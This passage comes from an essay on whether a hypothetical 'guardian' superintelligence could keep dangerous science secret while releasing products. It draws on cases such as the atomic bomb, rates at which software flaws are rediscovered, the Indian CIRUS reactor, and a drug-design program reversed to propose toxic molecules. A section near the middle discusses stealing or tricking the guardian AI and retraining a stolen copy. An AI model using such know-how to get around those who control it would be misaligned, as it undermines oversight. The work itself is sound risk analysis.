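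This does not seem to threaten obfuscation. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow says the exponent in OpenAI's algorithm grows like *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*). That is only slightly slower than *n* and eventually faster than *n* to the power 0.99. An algorithm that broke the four assumptions by way of 3-SAT would in general need an exponent that grew more slowly than every fixed power of *n*, and Fortnow says the new result does not get close to this. The algorithm also makes no practical difference yet. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that it tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

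The weaknesses in internet cryptography announced that December are still secret, so they are harder to assess. Anthropic and OpenAI say the new post-quantum standards rely on different mathematics, which does not share the weaknesses. Most of those standards use problems closely related to learning with errors, so the second assumption is probably unaffected. The companies gave no such assurance about elliptic curves, which belong to the older cryptography that the standards are meant to replace. A large quantum computer would break the elliptic curve assumption anyway, so a guardian that wanted to keep a secret for a century should not depend on this construction. The construction is also far too slow for ordinary software, though the guardian might find a better one.

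And all of this applies only to programs. There is no known way to obfuscate a molecule.

### Boxes that erase their contents

Banks keep some of their most important encryption keys in small computers built to resist tampering. In the late 1990s IBM's 4758 became the first to reach the highest level of the American government's security standard for such devices. IBM wrapped the electronics in a fine mesh of conductors and sealed them in resin. Drilling or cutting the mesh would break a conductor and make the device erase its keys. Other sensors detected extreme cold, radiation and unusual voltages, which an attacker might use to prevent the erasure.

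In 2001 two researchers at Cambridge, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton, found that a dishonest bank employee could get keys out of a 4758 without opening it, by sending it ordinary commands in a combination that the designers of its banking software had not foreseen. The casing had worked as intended. IBM changed the software, but any device has to respond to its users to be useful.

Erasure works well for a key because a key is only information, which electronics can delete in a fraction of a second. A piece of alloy or a gram of medicine can't be erased that way. Drexler proposed an incendiary charge for his sealed laboratories, but that would be too dangerous in a pacemaker. Even a device that only erased its own software could kill someone if a sensor failed or a battery ran down. Tamper response is therefore best suited to machines that people can do without, such as a tabletop drug synthesizer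 in a hospital that has two.

Companies can also frustrate analysis more cheaply by setting components in resin, using custom parts, labeling parts wrongly or adding features that do nothing. Samuelson and Scotchmer consider this spending socially wasteful and observe that a determined rival may still learn enough to compete. In Mansfield's sample, electronics firms reported no general move toward sealing their products in epoxy. Some of these tricks would be worse in medicine than in electronics. A useless extra ingredient in a drug might confuse a chemist, but it might also cause an allergic reaction, and a false label would give doctors good reason to distrust all other labels.

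### A contest that lasts for decades

Software companies sometimes protect their sales from reverse engineering by changing their products so often that a rival's analysis is out of date by the time it is finished. This would not protect a guardian's secret, because the old version still contains the knowledge and someone can keep it until better tools are available. The guardian has to design each product to withstand the tools that people will have in thirty or fifty years.

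Judging those tools by what people find difficult today would be risky. Computer scientists proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 1999 and built a large body of theory on it before AI refuted it 27 years later. A guardian would be better than anyone at predicting such surprises. It would have a large head start, and could test each design by trying to reverse-engineer it with better tools than its users had. But users could keep trying to reverse-engineer a product after its release, when the guardian could no longer change the design.

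The number of products matters too. Suppose a restricted field has yielded 20 products, and each has a 1 per cent chance per year of giving away the underlying theory. If these chances are independent, the probability that the theory stays secret for ten years is

0.99^(20 × 10) ≈ 0.13

The numbers are invented, and the chances would not be independent. Products from one field rely on the same principles, so a clue from one would help people understand the next. But if only a superintelligence could understand those principles, all 20 products might be safe. A guardian could reduce the risk by releasing fewer products, or by choosing ones that have little science in common.

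The guardian could also restrict the tools used to take products apart. In 1998 the United States banned most tools for breaking the copy protection on digital films and music. Samuelson and Scotchmer see some sense in this because it is easier to police a public market in tools than to watch what people do in private, but they think the law went too far and restricted many harmless activities. A guardian would have the same problem with higher stakes, since hospitals use sequencing machines to diagnose cancer and water companies use chemical analysis to look for poisons. Goertzel's AI Nanny, with surveillance everywhere, could allow the machines and forbid only certain uses of them. It would then be policing what people did with products they already had, as well as the research it had closed.

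The safest course would be for the guardian not to hand over the most revealing products. Every pharmacy could stock a simple drug whose structure reveals nothing about viruses, while an engineered virus could be injected only in clinics that the guardian ran. Even so, some of the virus would remain in patients' bodies for a while after they went home, and anyone who wanted a sample could ask a patient for blood.

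## What knowledge escapes even if no product can be taken apart?

Even if the guardian gave every injection itself and no sample ever reached a laboratory, people would still know that the cure worked. A biologist could also infer something about how it works from the leaflet. If a single dose stops an inherited disease for good, it has probably changed the patient's genes. If people who have already caught a certain harmless virus can't have the injection, the drug probably travels inside that virus, which their immune systems would attack. Some real gene therapies exclude patients for this reason.

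### What a working product proves

A general idea can be dangerous even without the details. Bostrom (2011) calls this risk an "idea hazard" in *Information Hazards*. Sometimes just seeing that something is possible helps an imitator.

One reason is money. A project is worth funding if it costs less than *p* × *V*, where *p* is the chance that it will work and *V* is the value of success. If experts gave a one-injection cure a 5 per cent chance, the search would justify spending at most a twentieth of the cure's value. Once the cure exists, *p* could be close to 1, and a budget twenty times as large might make sense. But the cure shows only that a superintelligence could make one, so *p* may still be small for human researchers.

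The German physicists whom Britain interned at a country house called Farm Hall in 1945 show how much experts can work out once they hear that something has been built. Germany had never made an all-out effort to build an atomic bomb, and when the physicists heard about Hiroshima on August 6, some of them did not believe it. That evening Werner Heisenberg guessed that a bomb would need about a ton of uranium 235. Eight days later, with only newspapers and the radio to go on, he gave his colleagues a lecture with a far smaller and roughly correct figure. He already knew the physics, but until then he had lacked a good enough reason to work the problem through.

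Secrecy can also reveal what it is meant to protect. Bostrom points out that someone who wants to do harm has countless options to search through, so anything that draws attention to the best ones helps them. An adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. A guardian's list of restricted fields would be a similar clue. The guardian could restrict harmless fields as well to make the list less informative, but people would then lose the benefits of open research in those fields too.

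### How long the atomic secret lasted

In 1945 Americans disagreed about how long their monopoly on the atomic bomb would last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, expected the Soviet Union to need up to 20 years to build one, partly because he thought it had little uranium. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime science, had estimated in 1944 that a capable country could catch up in three or four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

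That test is weak evidence for what proof of possibility can do alone, because the Soviet Union had several sources of help:

- The fact of the bomb gave the project priority. Soviet scientists had been working on one since 1943, but on a small scale. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put a committee under his police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of a huge program.
- The American government's own account of the project, published that August, described which ways of producing the explosive material had worked.
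- Spies supplied the design. The physicist Klaus Fuchs described the plutonium bomb in detail, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy.

The historian David Holloway judged that the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage. If so, the spies saved two or three years. They could not save more because the country still had to find uranium, build reactors and make plutonium, and its first production reactor started only in 1948. The consultants whose report the State Department published in 1946 had similarly thought that theoretical knowledge might save a rival "a year or so", or no time at all. It could save time by ruling out designs that would not work and letting the rival take several steps at once.

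Nobody can say how many years other governments saved by knowing that an atomic bomb worked, but that knowledge probably mattered more than the design. A government that doubted whether a bomb would work might never have paid for the reactors. Even if a guardian kept its designs from every spy, its products would still encourage competitors by showing what was possible, although the guardian could also stop them from building the facilities they needed.

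### How often people find the same thing twice

Other researchers can rediscover what the guardian knows without any hint from it. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and natural selection. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, argues that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are attending to the problem. Two years earlier he had proposed that all discoveries are in principle multiple, so the ones made only once need explaining (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*).

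One of Merton's examples is Henry Cavendish, who left many of his findings unpublished. Cavendish worked out the law of electrical force about twelve years before Charles Coulomb published it, and the law relating current to voltage 46 years before Georg Ohm did. Others made both discoveries without him, but whether that took twelve years or 46 would matter a lot to a guardian.

A list of cases can't show how often someone else would have made the same discovery, because other people stop looking once a discovery is public. Researchers have measured this rate for software flaws. Governments sometimes keep a flaw secret to use it for spying, and they need to know how soon somebody else will find it.

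*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017), a study by the think tank RAND, examined 207 flaws that a private research group had found and exploited between 2002 and 2016. In a typical year, other people found and disclosed 5.7 per cent of the flaws the group was holding. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined 2,679 serious flaws reported to the makers of four widely used programs. Different people had reported the same flaw in 12.7 per cent of cases, and in 21.9 per cent of those in Android. Herr, Schneier and Morris had given a range of 15 to 20 per cent a year in an earlier version, according to Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities*, but lowered it after finding that some of the duplicates came from Google's own testing software or from one person reporting twice.

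If the yearly chance of rediscovery is a constant *r*, half of all secrets will be gone after

ln(0.5) / ln(1 − *r*) years

| Estimate | Yearly rate | Half-life | Still secret after 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ablon | 5.7% | 12 years | 31% |
| Herr and colleagues, revised | 12.7% | 5 years | 7% |
| Herr and colleagues, low end of first version | 15% | 4 years | 4% |
| Herr and colleagues, Android only | 21.9% | 3 years | Under 1% |

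The real rates are not constant. In Android and Chrome, more than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. Ablon's 5.7 per cent probably understates the yearly risk for one flaw, because the group kept adding flaws that were at risk for only part of the year. From the same data, Ablon estimated that a flaw stays out of public knowledge for 6.9 years on average, which would mean a half-life of about five years if the rate were constant. Both studies also miss everyone who found a flaw and kept quiet about it, and a guardian would worry most about those people.

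Attention seems to matter as much as difficulty in how soon a flaw is found. The Heartbleed flaw went unnoticed for years in OpenSSL, which much of the web relied on for encryption, until a Google researcher and a Finnish company found it independently within days of each other. Herr and colleagues note that OpenSSL's records credit only the Google researcher, so their count of rediscovered flaws in OpenSSL is probably too low.

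AI has made such coincidences much more common, because people who use similar tools look in similar places. In remarks quoted by Willison (2026), Willy Tarreau, who helps maintain Linux, said that its security team was getting two or three reports a week around 2024 and five to ten a day by early 2026. He added that every day the team now gets reports of the same flaw from different people, which had never happened before. The Linux kernel's *Security bugs* guidelines now tell people to treat any flaw they found with AI as public, because several researchers tend to find it at once, "often on the same day".

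### Why a policed field should be slower

A guardian could greatly reduce the number of people trying to rediscover its secrets. Suppose rediscovery depends on how many people are searching and how likely each is to succeed. If policing removed 99 per cent of the searchers, a secret's half-life would rise from five years to about 500.

This would be too optimistic, because closing one field does not stop progress in the others. In Merton's terms, the guardian removes investigators while the stock of knowledge and tools keeps growing. If better tools doubled each remaining searcher's chance of success every 20 years, the half-life would be about 85 years instead of 500. (All these figures except the five years are invented.) The guardian's own products could be among those tools.

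A restricted field would also be safer than a software flaw because a flaw is a single mistake that anyone can study at home, whereas a method for making a new plague would probably take many separate discoveries and much laboratory work, which the guardian could interrupt at any point. The guardian would have more trouble with discoveries that people can make by thinking, as GCHQ's mathematicians did with public-key cryptography. It would also have to control other AI systems closely, since a capable one could do the work of thousands of the researchers the guardian had removed.

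### Secrets that people keep

Secrets also get out through the people who know them. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, models how this risk grows with the size of the group. If each of *N* insiders has a chance *p* per year of exposing the secret, on purpose or by accident, then the chance that it is out after *t* years is

*L* = 1 − exp(−*t*[1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*])

Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that insiders had exposed: the NSA's PRISM surveillance program, bad forensic science at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which American officials left men with syphilis untreated. Using assumptions that favored the secret-keepers, he got a *p* of about four in a million. Even at that rate, at most 2,531 people could share a secret for five years while keeping the risk of exposure below 5 per cent. For a century, the limit would be 125 people.

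The model underestimates the risk of exposure for large groups because the part in square brackets can't exceed 1. It gives a secret known to a million people a 37 per cent chance of lasting a year, but replacing that part with *N* times *p* would give less than 2 per cent. The difference is minor for small groups. The 2016 paper also allowed the chance that a secret had been exposed to fall as insiders died, although exposure can't be undone. Grimes's later *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021) avoids this second problem by adding up the risk over time.

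The choice of cases is a more serious weakness. Grimes acknowledges that using only secrets that came out could make *p* too high, but his low estimate seems far too small for a secret that a foreign government wants. If about 5,000 people worked for two and a half years at Los Alamos, where the Manhattan Project designed the bomb, the model predicts 0.05 leaks. At least three people there spied for the Soviet Union, which implies a *p* about sixty times higher, close to Grimes's figure for the FBI case. At that rate, no more than two people could share a secret for a century with a risk of exposure below 5 per cent.

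A guardian AI could do better than any of these organizations because it would not need human insiders. With *N* at zero, this kind of leak would disappear. It would return if the guardian showed its work to outside assessors, and even a small panel would pose a serious risk over a century.

### Stealing the guardian

Removing human insiders concentrates the hazardous knowledge in one place. Fuchs could pass on only what he had seen, but a thief who copied the guardian might get the knowledge of every restricted field, along with a researcher able to extend it. A present-day AI model with a trillion parameters fits on a portable drive. A guardian might be much larger, but it would still be software, and its owner might not notice that it had been copied.

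A thief who stole the file would still need a great deal of computing power, which a guardian could watch for, and would have to make the copy cooperate. An aligned copy might refuse to help, though the thief could try to retrain it. It may be easier to trick the original guardian into revealing something, as the Cambridge researchers did with IBM's sealed device.

The guardian could delete hazardous results once it had made the product, as Drexler's leading force would have destroyed its early records. This would protect against someone who stole only the files, but it would do little against someone who stole the guardian, because a system that made the discovery once could make it again. Splitting the guardian between several sites, so that no site held a working copy, would help more.

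A guardian capable of policing the whole world should be able to guard its own computers. The danger is probably greatest early on, before it has that power, when the people who build it can still copy it.

### Do products weaken the motive?

Drexler expected safe products to reduce the temptation to steal or redevelop the technology behind them. Bostrom's account of idea hazards suggests that each product increases that temptation by showing what the field can do. Both effects are likely, but in different people.

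Suppose that 90 per cent of those who would look for the secret want its benefits and 10 per cent want a weapon. If the product satisfies 95 per cent of the first group, 14.5 per cent of the original searchers carry on. If knowing that the goal is possible makes each of them five times as likely to succeed, the total rate of rediscovery is 14.5 × 5 = 72.5 per cent of what it was. Everyone who wants a weapon is still looking, and each is five times as likely to find one, even though the lower total looks like a modest success for Drexler.

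Drexler's argument is stronger if those people can't do the research themselves and depend on what others publish, because fewer well-meaning researchers would then mean fewer results for them to use. It is weaker against a government with its own scientists. Stalin would still have wanted a bomb however much electricity or however many isotopes he was given, and some governments would want the knowledge just to avoid depending on the guardian.

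The balance also depends on how surprising the product is. A better vaccine against a familiar disease proves little, because most biologists already think one is possible. A drug that reversed aging would satisfy far more people, but every rival would also learn from it that something they had thought hopeless was possible.

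## Could a beneficial product be turned to catastrophic use?

Someone can misuse a product without knowing how it works, as long as they know what it does. An arsonist can burn down a house without knowing why gasoline burns. A guardian AI could therefore keep all the knowledge behind a product secret, and the product could still let a few people kill a great many others.

Fertilizer is the familiar example. In 1995 Timothy McVeigh killed 168 people in Oklahoma City with a truck bomb made mostly of fertilizer. Restricting the product helps only partly. In the 1970s Northern Ireland banned the fertilizers most useful for bombs, and the Irish Republican Army learned to use the weaker kind that farmers could still buy. Governments tolerate some of this risk because farmers need fertilizer to grow food and because a truck bomb can't destroy a civilization. A guardian whose mandate covers only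 catastrophic technologies could tolerate it too, but some products could do far more damage.

### A research reactor in India

In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor called CIRUS, and the United States agreed to supply the heavy water the reactor needed. Schneider recalled in *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a State Department cable, that India promised in 1956 to use the water only for peaceful atomic research and energy. The reactor started in 1960 and, like others of its kind, produced plutonium as it ran. On May 18, 1974, India tested a nuclear device containing plutonium from CIRUS.

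India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". According to the National Security Archive, Canada had attached only minimal safeguards to the reactor, and India insisted it was free to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose, including explosives. The United States had rejected this reading in 1970, telling India that nobody could distinguish a peaceful nuclear explosion from a weapons test. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, had also warned India not to use Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device.

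According to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), Canadian officials pointed out in early 1972 that India had stopped releasing plutonium statistics about 18 months earlier. That August, American intelligence analysts put the chances that India had decided to test at "roughly even". The test still surprised American officials, partly because the Nixon administration had given the subject a low priority. A guardian with worldwide surveillance would probably have noticed more, but it would still have had to decide when suspicion justified taking the reactor away.

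The reactor would have produced the same plutonium even if its physics had been kept secret. But to turn the used fuel into a bomb, India also needed the chemistry to extract the plutonium and the knowledge to design a device. A guardian that had closed those fields would have made both much harder to get. Secrecy helps in this case only because the misuser needed more than the product itself.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, says it was created after India's nuclear test demonstrated that technology transferred for peaceful purposes "could be misused". Canada stopped sending fuel and equipment to India, but the Soviet Union supplied replacements. A guardian AI would have no rival suppliers to undercut its penalties in this way.

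### A drug-design program with one setting reversed

The drug company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals used a computer program to propose new medicines. The program generated molecules and scored them, giving lower scores to those predicted to be toxic. When a Swiss arms control conference invited the company to discuss misuse, its researchers reversed that part of the score so that toxic molecules scored higher. In less than six hours, the program listed about 40,000 candidates, including a known chemical weapon and new molecules predicted to be even more toxic.

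According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), the researchers had spent decades using computers to improve health and said the possibility of misuse "had never previously struck us". They made none of the molecules. A later review, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, points out that the exercise showed how easily someone could redirect the program, but did not establish that the molecules were as toxic as predicted.

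The program's safety feature made it dangerous. To avoid poisons, a program must be able to identify them, and whoever controls it can use that ability to steer toward them without knowing how it works. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* describes the same problem in AI models trained on biological data, where a model that helps design an antibody against a virus could also help make a virus more dangerous.

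Secrecy can even favor the attacker. A poisoner doesn't need to know how a poison works, but knowing could help a doctor find an antidote for the victims. If the poison came from a field of research restricted to the guardian, the doctor would have to ask the guardian for an antidote.

### What makes a product dangerous

A product that can do many things is easier to repurpose. A drug that corrects one faulty gene may be useless to a poisoner, while a machine that makes any molecule on request could make medicines or weapons. The guardian's customers would often prefer the general machine because it can do more, and attackers would prefer it for the same reason.

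A product's power matters because it limits the direct damage the product can do. A battery can't release more energy than it holds, so a guardian could estimate an upper limit on the direct damage from one battery without imagining every misuse. This reasoning is weaker for a product that supplies a small missing part of something larger. A very precise timer stores almost no energy, but it might be the one component that a weapon maker couldn't build.

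If a product can copy itself, the amount released no longer limits how much an attacker can have. Thirty doublings turn one copy into more than a billion, so an attacker who got only a thousandth of the sample they wanted would need only about ten extra doublings to make up the difference. The guardian could not reliably recall the product either, since one missed copy would be enough to start again. But replication can also be much of the benefit, as it is for a farmer who saves seed from an improved crop and doesn't have to buy more.

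Some products become dangerous only when combined. A program that designs molecules and a service that makes them to order are both useful to medicine, but together they could let someone design a harmful substance and have it made.

### Half a million pairs

The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of products. With *n* products there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 triples. A thousand products form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples.

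A superintelligent guardian could quickly check every combination of three of its thousand products. If it ran a thousand copies of itself and each check took one second, it would finish in about two days. But people would also combine the guardian's products with things they already had. If shops sell a million ordinary products, there are about 500 trillion ways to combine one of the guardian's products with two of them. The guardian would have to dismiss most of these in large groups, for example by treating all kitchen chairs as equivalent.

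Mistakes would be a bigger problem than speed. Suppose one triple in ten million is dangerous, so that the guardian's own products form about 17 dangerous triples. If the guardian has a 99 per cent chance of recognizing each one, independently of the others, it has about a 16 per cent chance of missing at least one. If it also wrongly flagged just one safe triple in a million, about two in five products would appear in at least one flagged triple. Withholding all of those would lose many good products, though removing one product from each flagged triple would be enough.

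The same three products could also be combined in different amounts, at different scales and for different ends, so the guardian would have to judge whether anybody could ever do something catastrophic with them. To answer no, it would have to assume that people will not think of a use it has missed. That is reasonable for one person on one afternoon, since a superintelligence should be more imaginative, but it is less reasonable for billions of people over fifty years, because they will have new tools and will discover some effects by accident.

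The guardian could avoid predicting human ingenuity by assuming it has no limit. It would then consider only what is physically possible with a product and everything else people can get. This is safer but much more restrictive, because the guardian would count misuses that no human would ever discover.

A compromise is to look at the steps a misuser has to complete. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* (Campbell, Herington and White, 2026) describes chemical misuse as a chain in which someone has to choose a means of causing harm, design it, make it, test it and deploy it. Each step is a barrier whose height depends on the person's skill and resources. A guardian could record which barriers each product lowers, and make sure the products on sale never together lowered all of them for the same kind of weapon. It would then have a few lists to check instead of trillions of combinations,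 but the lists would be only as good as the guardian's knowledge of the possible weapons.

### Limits and what they cost

The most direct safeguard is to make a product that does only one thing. Drexler's limited assemblers are an extreme example. But this restriction also prevents good uses that nobody planned, such as making skateboards from roller skates.

For software, it can be hard to remove the dangerous ability even if the designer accepts that tradeoff. Campbell and colleagues tested whether leaving data on the most toxic molecules out of training would keep a model from predicting them. They used artificial data and a harmless stand-in for toxicity, how readily real molecules dissolve in fat, and treated the highest values as sensitive. Leaving those values out did not reliably stop the models from predicting them, because a model can extrapolate from the values that remain. Corrupting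 the sensitive data with random errors worked better.

The corrupted data could also make medicine less safe, since drug designers need accurate warnings about toxicity. Campbell and colleagues acknowledge this conflict. They aim to stop only individuals and small groups, because a government might rebuild the data and the model. A guardian that policed the field could make that rebuilding much harder.

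Dose and quantity limits work when harm requires a large amount. If a weapon needed 10,000 doses of a drug and each patient received one, an attacker would have to collect from 10,000 patients. But people do cooperate to get around such limits. American pharmacies have restricted sales of certain cold medicines since 2006 because criminals were turning them into an illegal drug, and gangs responded by sending many buyers to purchase a little each. A guardian could detect this, but it would have to record who bought what in every sale. A strict limit would also hurt a hospital that suddenly had a thousand casualties and supplies for fifty.

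Remote disabling lets the supplier switch a product off after it has gone to the wrong person. In 2022, Russian forces took farm machinery from a dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol and moved some of it to Chechnya, where the thieves found that somebody had locked it remotely. They could still sell it for parts. A more careful thief could also block the signal, so a dangerous device would need to stop working unless it regularly received permission to continue. An interrupted connection would then shut down honest users too, and anyone who captured the guardian's signal could shut down everybody. (Leasing and remote disabling also make users dependent on the provider.)

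Hiding the mechanism does help protect these limits, because a user who doesn't know how a device works will find it harder to remove the part that restricts it. Secrecy is more useful for this than for concealing what the device can do, which users will learn anyway.

### Weaker fuel for research reactors

Nuclear engineers have made a product harder to use in weapons after customers already had it. Research reactors supply neutrons for experiments and for making medical isotopes. Many of those built before the late 1970s used highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium 235 and sometimes more than 90 per cent. The most enriched fuel is suitable for weapons. Since 1978 the United States has helped operators switch to fuel enriched to less than 20 per cent. This is a practical form of the 1946 idea of denaturing.

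By December 2025 the program had converted or confirmed the shutdown of 111 reactors, according to *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025), from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the American agency that runs the program. The total overstates how many reactors kept working on weaker fuel. The National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016) counted nine conversions and 17 shutdowns between 2009 and 2014, and very few of the shutdowns resulted from efforts to reduce the use of highly enriched uranium. Over the same period the target date for finishing slipped from 2018 to 2035, partly because the program had added reactors to its list and partly because a new fuel had failed tests.

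The reactors that remain are hard to convert because their users need intense neutron beams. To keep the same amount of uranium 235 in less enriched fuel, engineers must pack more uranium into the same space. One of the most powerful, FRM II in Munich, still runs on highly enriched fuel. In November 2026 its fuel maker produced the first full-sized plates of a much denser replacement, using depleted uranium for practice. World Nuclear News' *Fuel plates milestone for FRM-II conversion* (2026) reports that the next test, with enriched uranium, is due in 2028.

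A reactor may still be less useful for research after a successful conversion to less enriched fuel. Hanson, Cheng and colleagues analyzed a design for the reactor at NIST, the American standards agency, that would use such fuel and keep the same refueling schedule. The extra uranium 238 in the fuel would reduce the number of neutrons reaching the experiments.

After a reactor is converted, its old fuel remains dangerous until someone removes it. The University of Michigan began converting its reactor in 1981, but the highly enriched spent fuel stayed on campus until October 1987, so the threat from that fuel was largely unchanged for almost six years. By 2014 the return programs had removed about 5,000 kilograms of weapon-usable material from sites around the world, but several tons more were outside their scope.

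Experts also disagree about whether the 20 per cent line is low enough. Many new power reactors would use HALEU, fuel enriched to just below that line, in much larger amounts than research reactors need. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Analysis Published in Science Finds High Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel* (2024) reports that an analysis in Science concluded that HALEU could be used directly in weapons, contrary to a common assumption. The American Nuclear Society (2024) disputed the article's concerns in an open letter. NNSA (2025) responded that it had regularly assessed the risks and planned to commission a National Academies report, but that its existing reports were largely classified.

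A superintelligence could presumably design a better fuel in less than fifty years and know exactly where to set the limit. But it could not quickly replace equipment around the world, so it would do better to build the limit into the product before releasing it.

### A reactor in a sealed box

The small, sealed, transportable, autonomous reactor, or SSTAR, was a proposed American reactor that would supply power without giving customers access to the fuel. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory did much of the research. The encyclopedia article *Small, sealed, transportable, autonomous reactor* describes a unit that would produce between 10 and 100 megawatts for 30 years. The larger version would be about 15 meters high and 3 meters wide, and weigh 500 tonnes. The supplier would deliver the reactor sealed, monitor it remotely and take it back after use, so the customer would never need to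 refuel it.

This arrangement combines a single purpose, a lease and remote monitoring, and it would have blocked the route India took. In ordinary use, nobody in the customer's country would handle spent fuel, and thieves could hardly carry off a 500-tonne reactor unnoticed. But SSTAR would convert some of its uranium into plutonium as it ran, so it would contain material useful for a weapon throughout its life. The host government could break the seal. The supplier would learn of this through monitoring, but somebody would still have to stop the government before it extracted the plutonium.

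A guardian could respond much faster than the suppliers did in 1974 if it had forces within reach of every reactor. The customer would also give up a good deal, since a growing town could not enlarge its sealed reactor and local engineers could not open it to investigate a strange noise. Where a cable could reach the town, it would be safer for the guardian to run the reactor elsewhere and sell only the electricity.

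SSTAR was never built, but interest in small reactors has returned. In July 2026 the US Department of Energy conditionally allocated HALEU to a microreactor for the Air Force, according to World Nuclear News' *Radiant and NASA awarded US HALEU allocations* (2026).

### What the guardian could release

These cases suggest sorting products by the worst thing a capable person could do with them, not by how well they hide their secrets.

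| Product | Release | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A drug with one narrow effect, or a sweetener | Freely | Even a large stock could do little harm |
| Ordinary structural materials and small batteries | Freely, with checks on unusual purchases | Harm grows with quantity and has a ceiling |
| A drug-design program or a machine that makes many molecules | Supervised service | A small change can redirect it |
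| A power source that contains weapon material | Supervised service | The customer needs the electricity, not the contents |
| An engineered virus that treats patients but cannot spread | Supervised service, in the guardian's clinics | A sample could help someone build something worse |
| An unrestricted machine that can build copies of itself | Not at all | One stolen machine is enough |
| An organism that spreads by itself and could become a weapon | Not at all | Nobody can supervise or recall it |

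The researchers who reversed the drug-design program suggested a mild form of supervised service, in which developers would let people use such models through a public interface and so have more control over how people used them. A guardian could go further and compare requests from different customers, since a dangerous project might consist of ten requests that each look innocent. It could also change a service's rules when a new product created a dangerous combination, which it could not do with something it had already sold.

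Some products in the last two rows would be very valuable, but a guardian could often get much of the benefit another way. A vaccine that spread from fox to fox might end rabies in the wild cheaply, but nobody could control where it went. European countries have instead eliminated fox rabies from most of the continent by scattering vaccine baits. This takes more work, and the baits have to reach enough of the foxes.

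## How can a product be shown safe when its mechanism is hidden?

Doctors already prescribe drugs that nobody can fully explain. Lithium has helped people with bipolar disorder for decades, and its American label still gives the mechanism as unknown. Since 1962 American law has required "substantial evidence" that a new drug works, which usually comes from trials comparing patients randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo. The manufacturer doesn't have to show why the drug works. In 2012 Elisabet Gregori-Puigjané and her colleagues reported that 7 per cent of approved drugs had no known primary target (the molecule in the body that a drug acts on), and that up to 18 per cent lacked a well-defined mechanism.

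Trials can also show that a treatment is harmful when its mechanism suggests it should help. In the 1980s cardiologists gave some heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often come before sudden death. But when researchers compared two of these drugs with placebos, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died over about ten months, against 26 of 743 on placebos.

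A guardian AI's cure for a brain disease would still be harder to judge than lithium, because regulators would have little evidence besides the trial. For lithium, they also know what the drug is made of, have read the animal studies and can inspect the factories.

### What a known mechanism adds

Knowing the mechanism helps doctors predict interactions. Some early antidepressants caused dangerous surges in blood pressure when patients ate cheese. The drugs block an enzyme that breaks down tyramine, a substance in aged cheese. Once researchers understood this, doctors could warn patients about other foods rich in tyramine without waiting for reports of harm from each one.

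Knowing the mechanism also helps identify who should not take a drug. The malaria drug primaquine destroys red blood cells in some people, and in 1956 researchers traced this to an inherited shortage of one enzyme. Doctors can now test for the shortage before prescribing the drug.

Rare harms are easier to treat when doctors can find the cause. In early 2021, about one in every 50,000 to 100,000 recipients of AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine developed unusual blood clots. The problem had not shown up in trials with tens of thousands of participants. Within weeks, researchers found that the patients had antibodies against a protein involved in clotting, much as in a known reaction to the drug heparin. This finding gave doctors a blood test and a treatment.

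The guardian would know the mechanism of its own cure, so it could list every dangerous interaction with existing drugs in the leaflet. But the leaflet could not cover a drug that someone invented ten years later in a field still open to other researchers. Doctors would have to ask the guardian about each new combination, or they would discover the dangerous ones only when patients were harmed.

### What it means when nobody in a trial dies

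Suppose a product kills each user with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that a trial with *n* people sees no deaths is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is so high that this chance is below 5 per cent, a trial without deaths is good evidence that the real risk is lower. Setting the chance equal to 5 per cent gives

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval, so the real risk may be far lower, or zero.

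| People tested, with no deaths | Highest risk still plausible | Deaths at that risk if 8 billion people use the product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 8 million |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 80 |

Most new drugs reach the market after trials with a few thousand people. That is usually acceptable because the first buyers are also few, and doctors report problems as sales grow. A guardian that gave a new product to everyone at once would lose this protection. If it instead began with 3 million people and the real risk of death was one in a million, about three of them would die on average, and the chance of at least one death would be 95 per cent. Investigators could then stop the release before it killed thousands.

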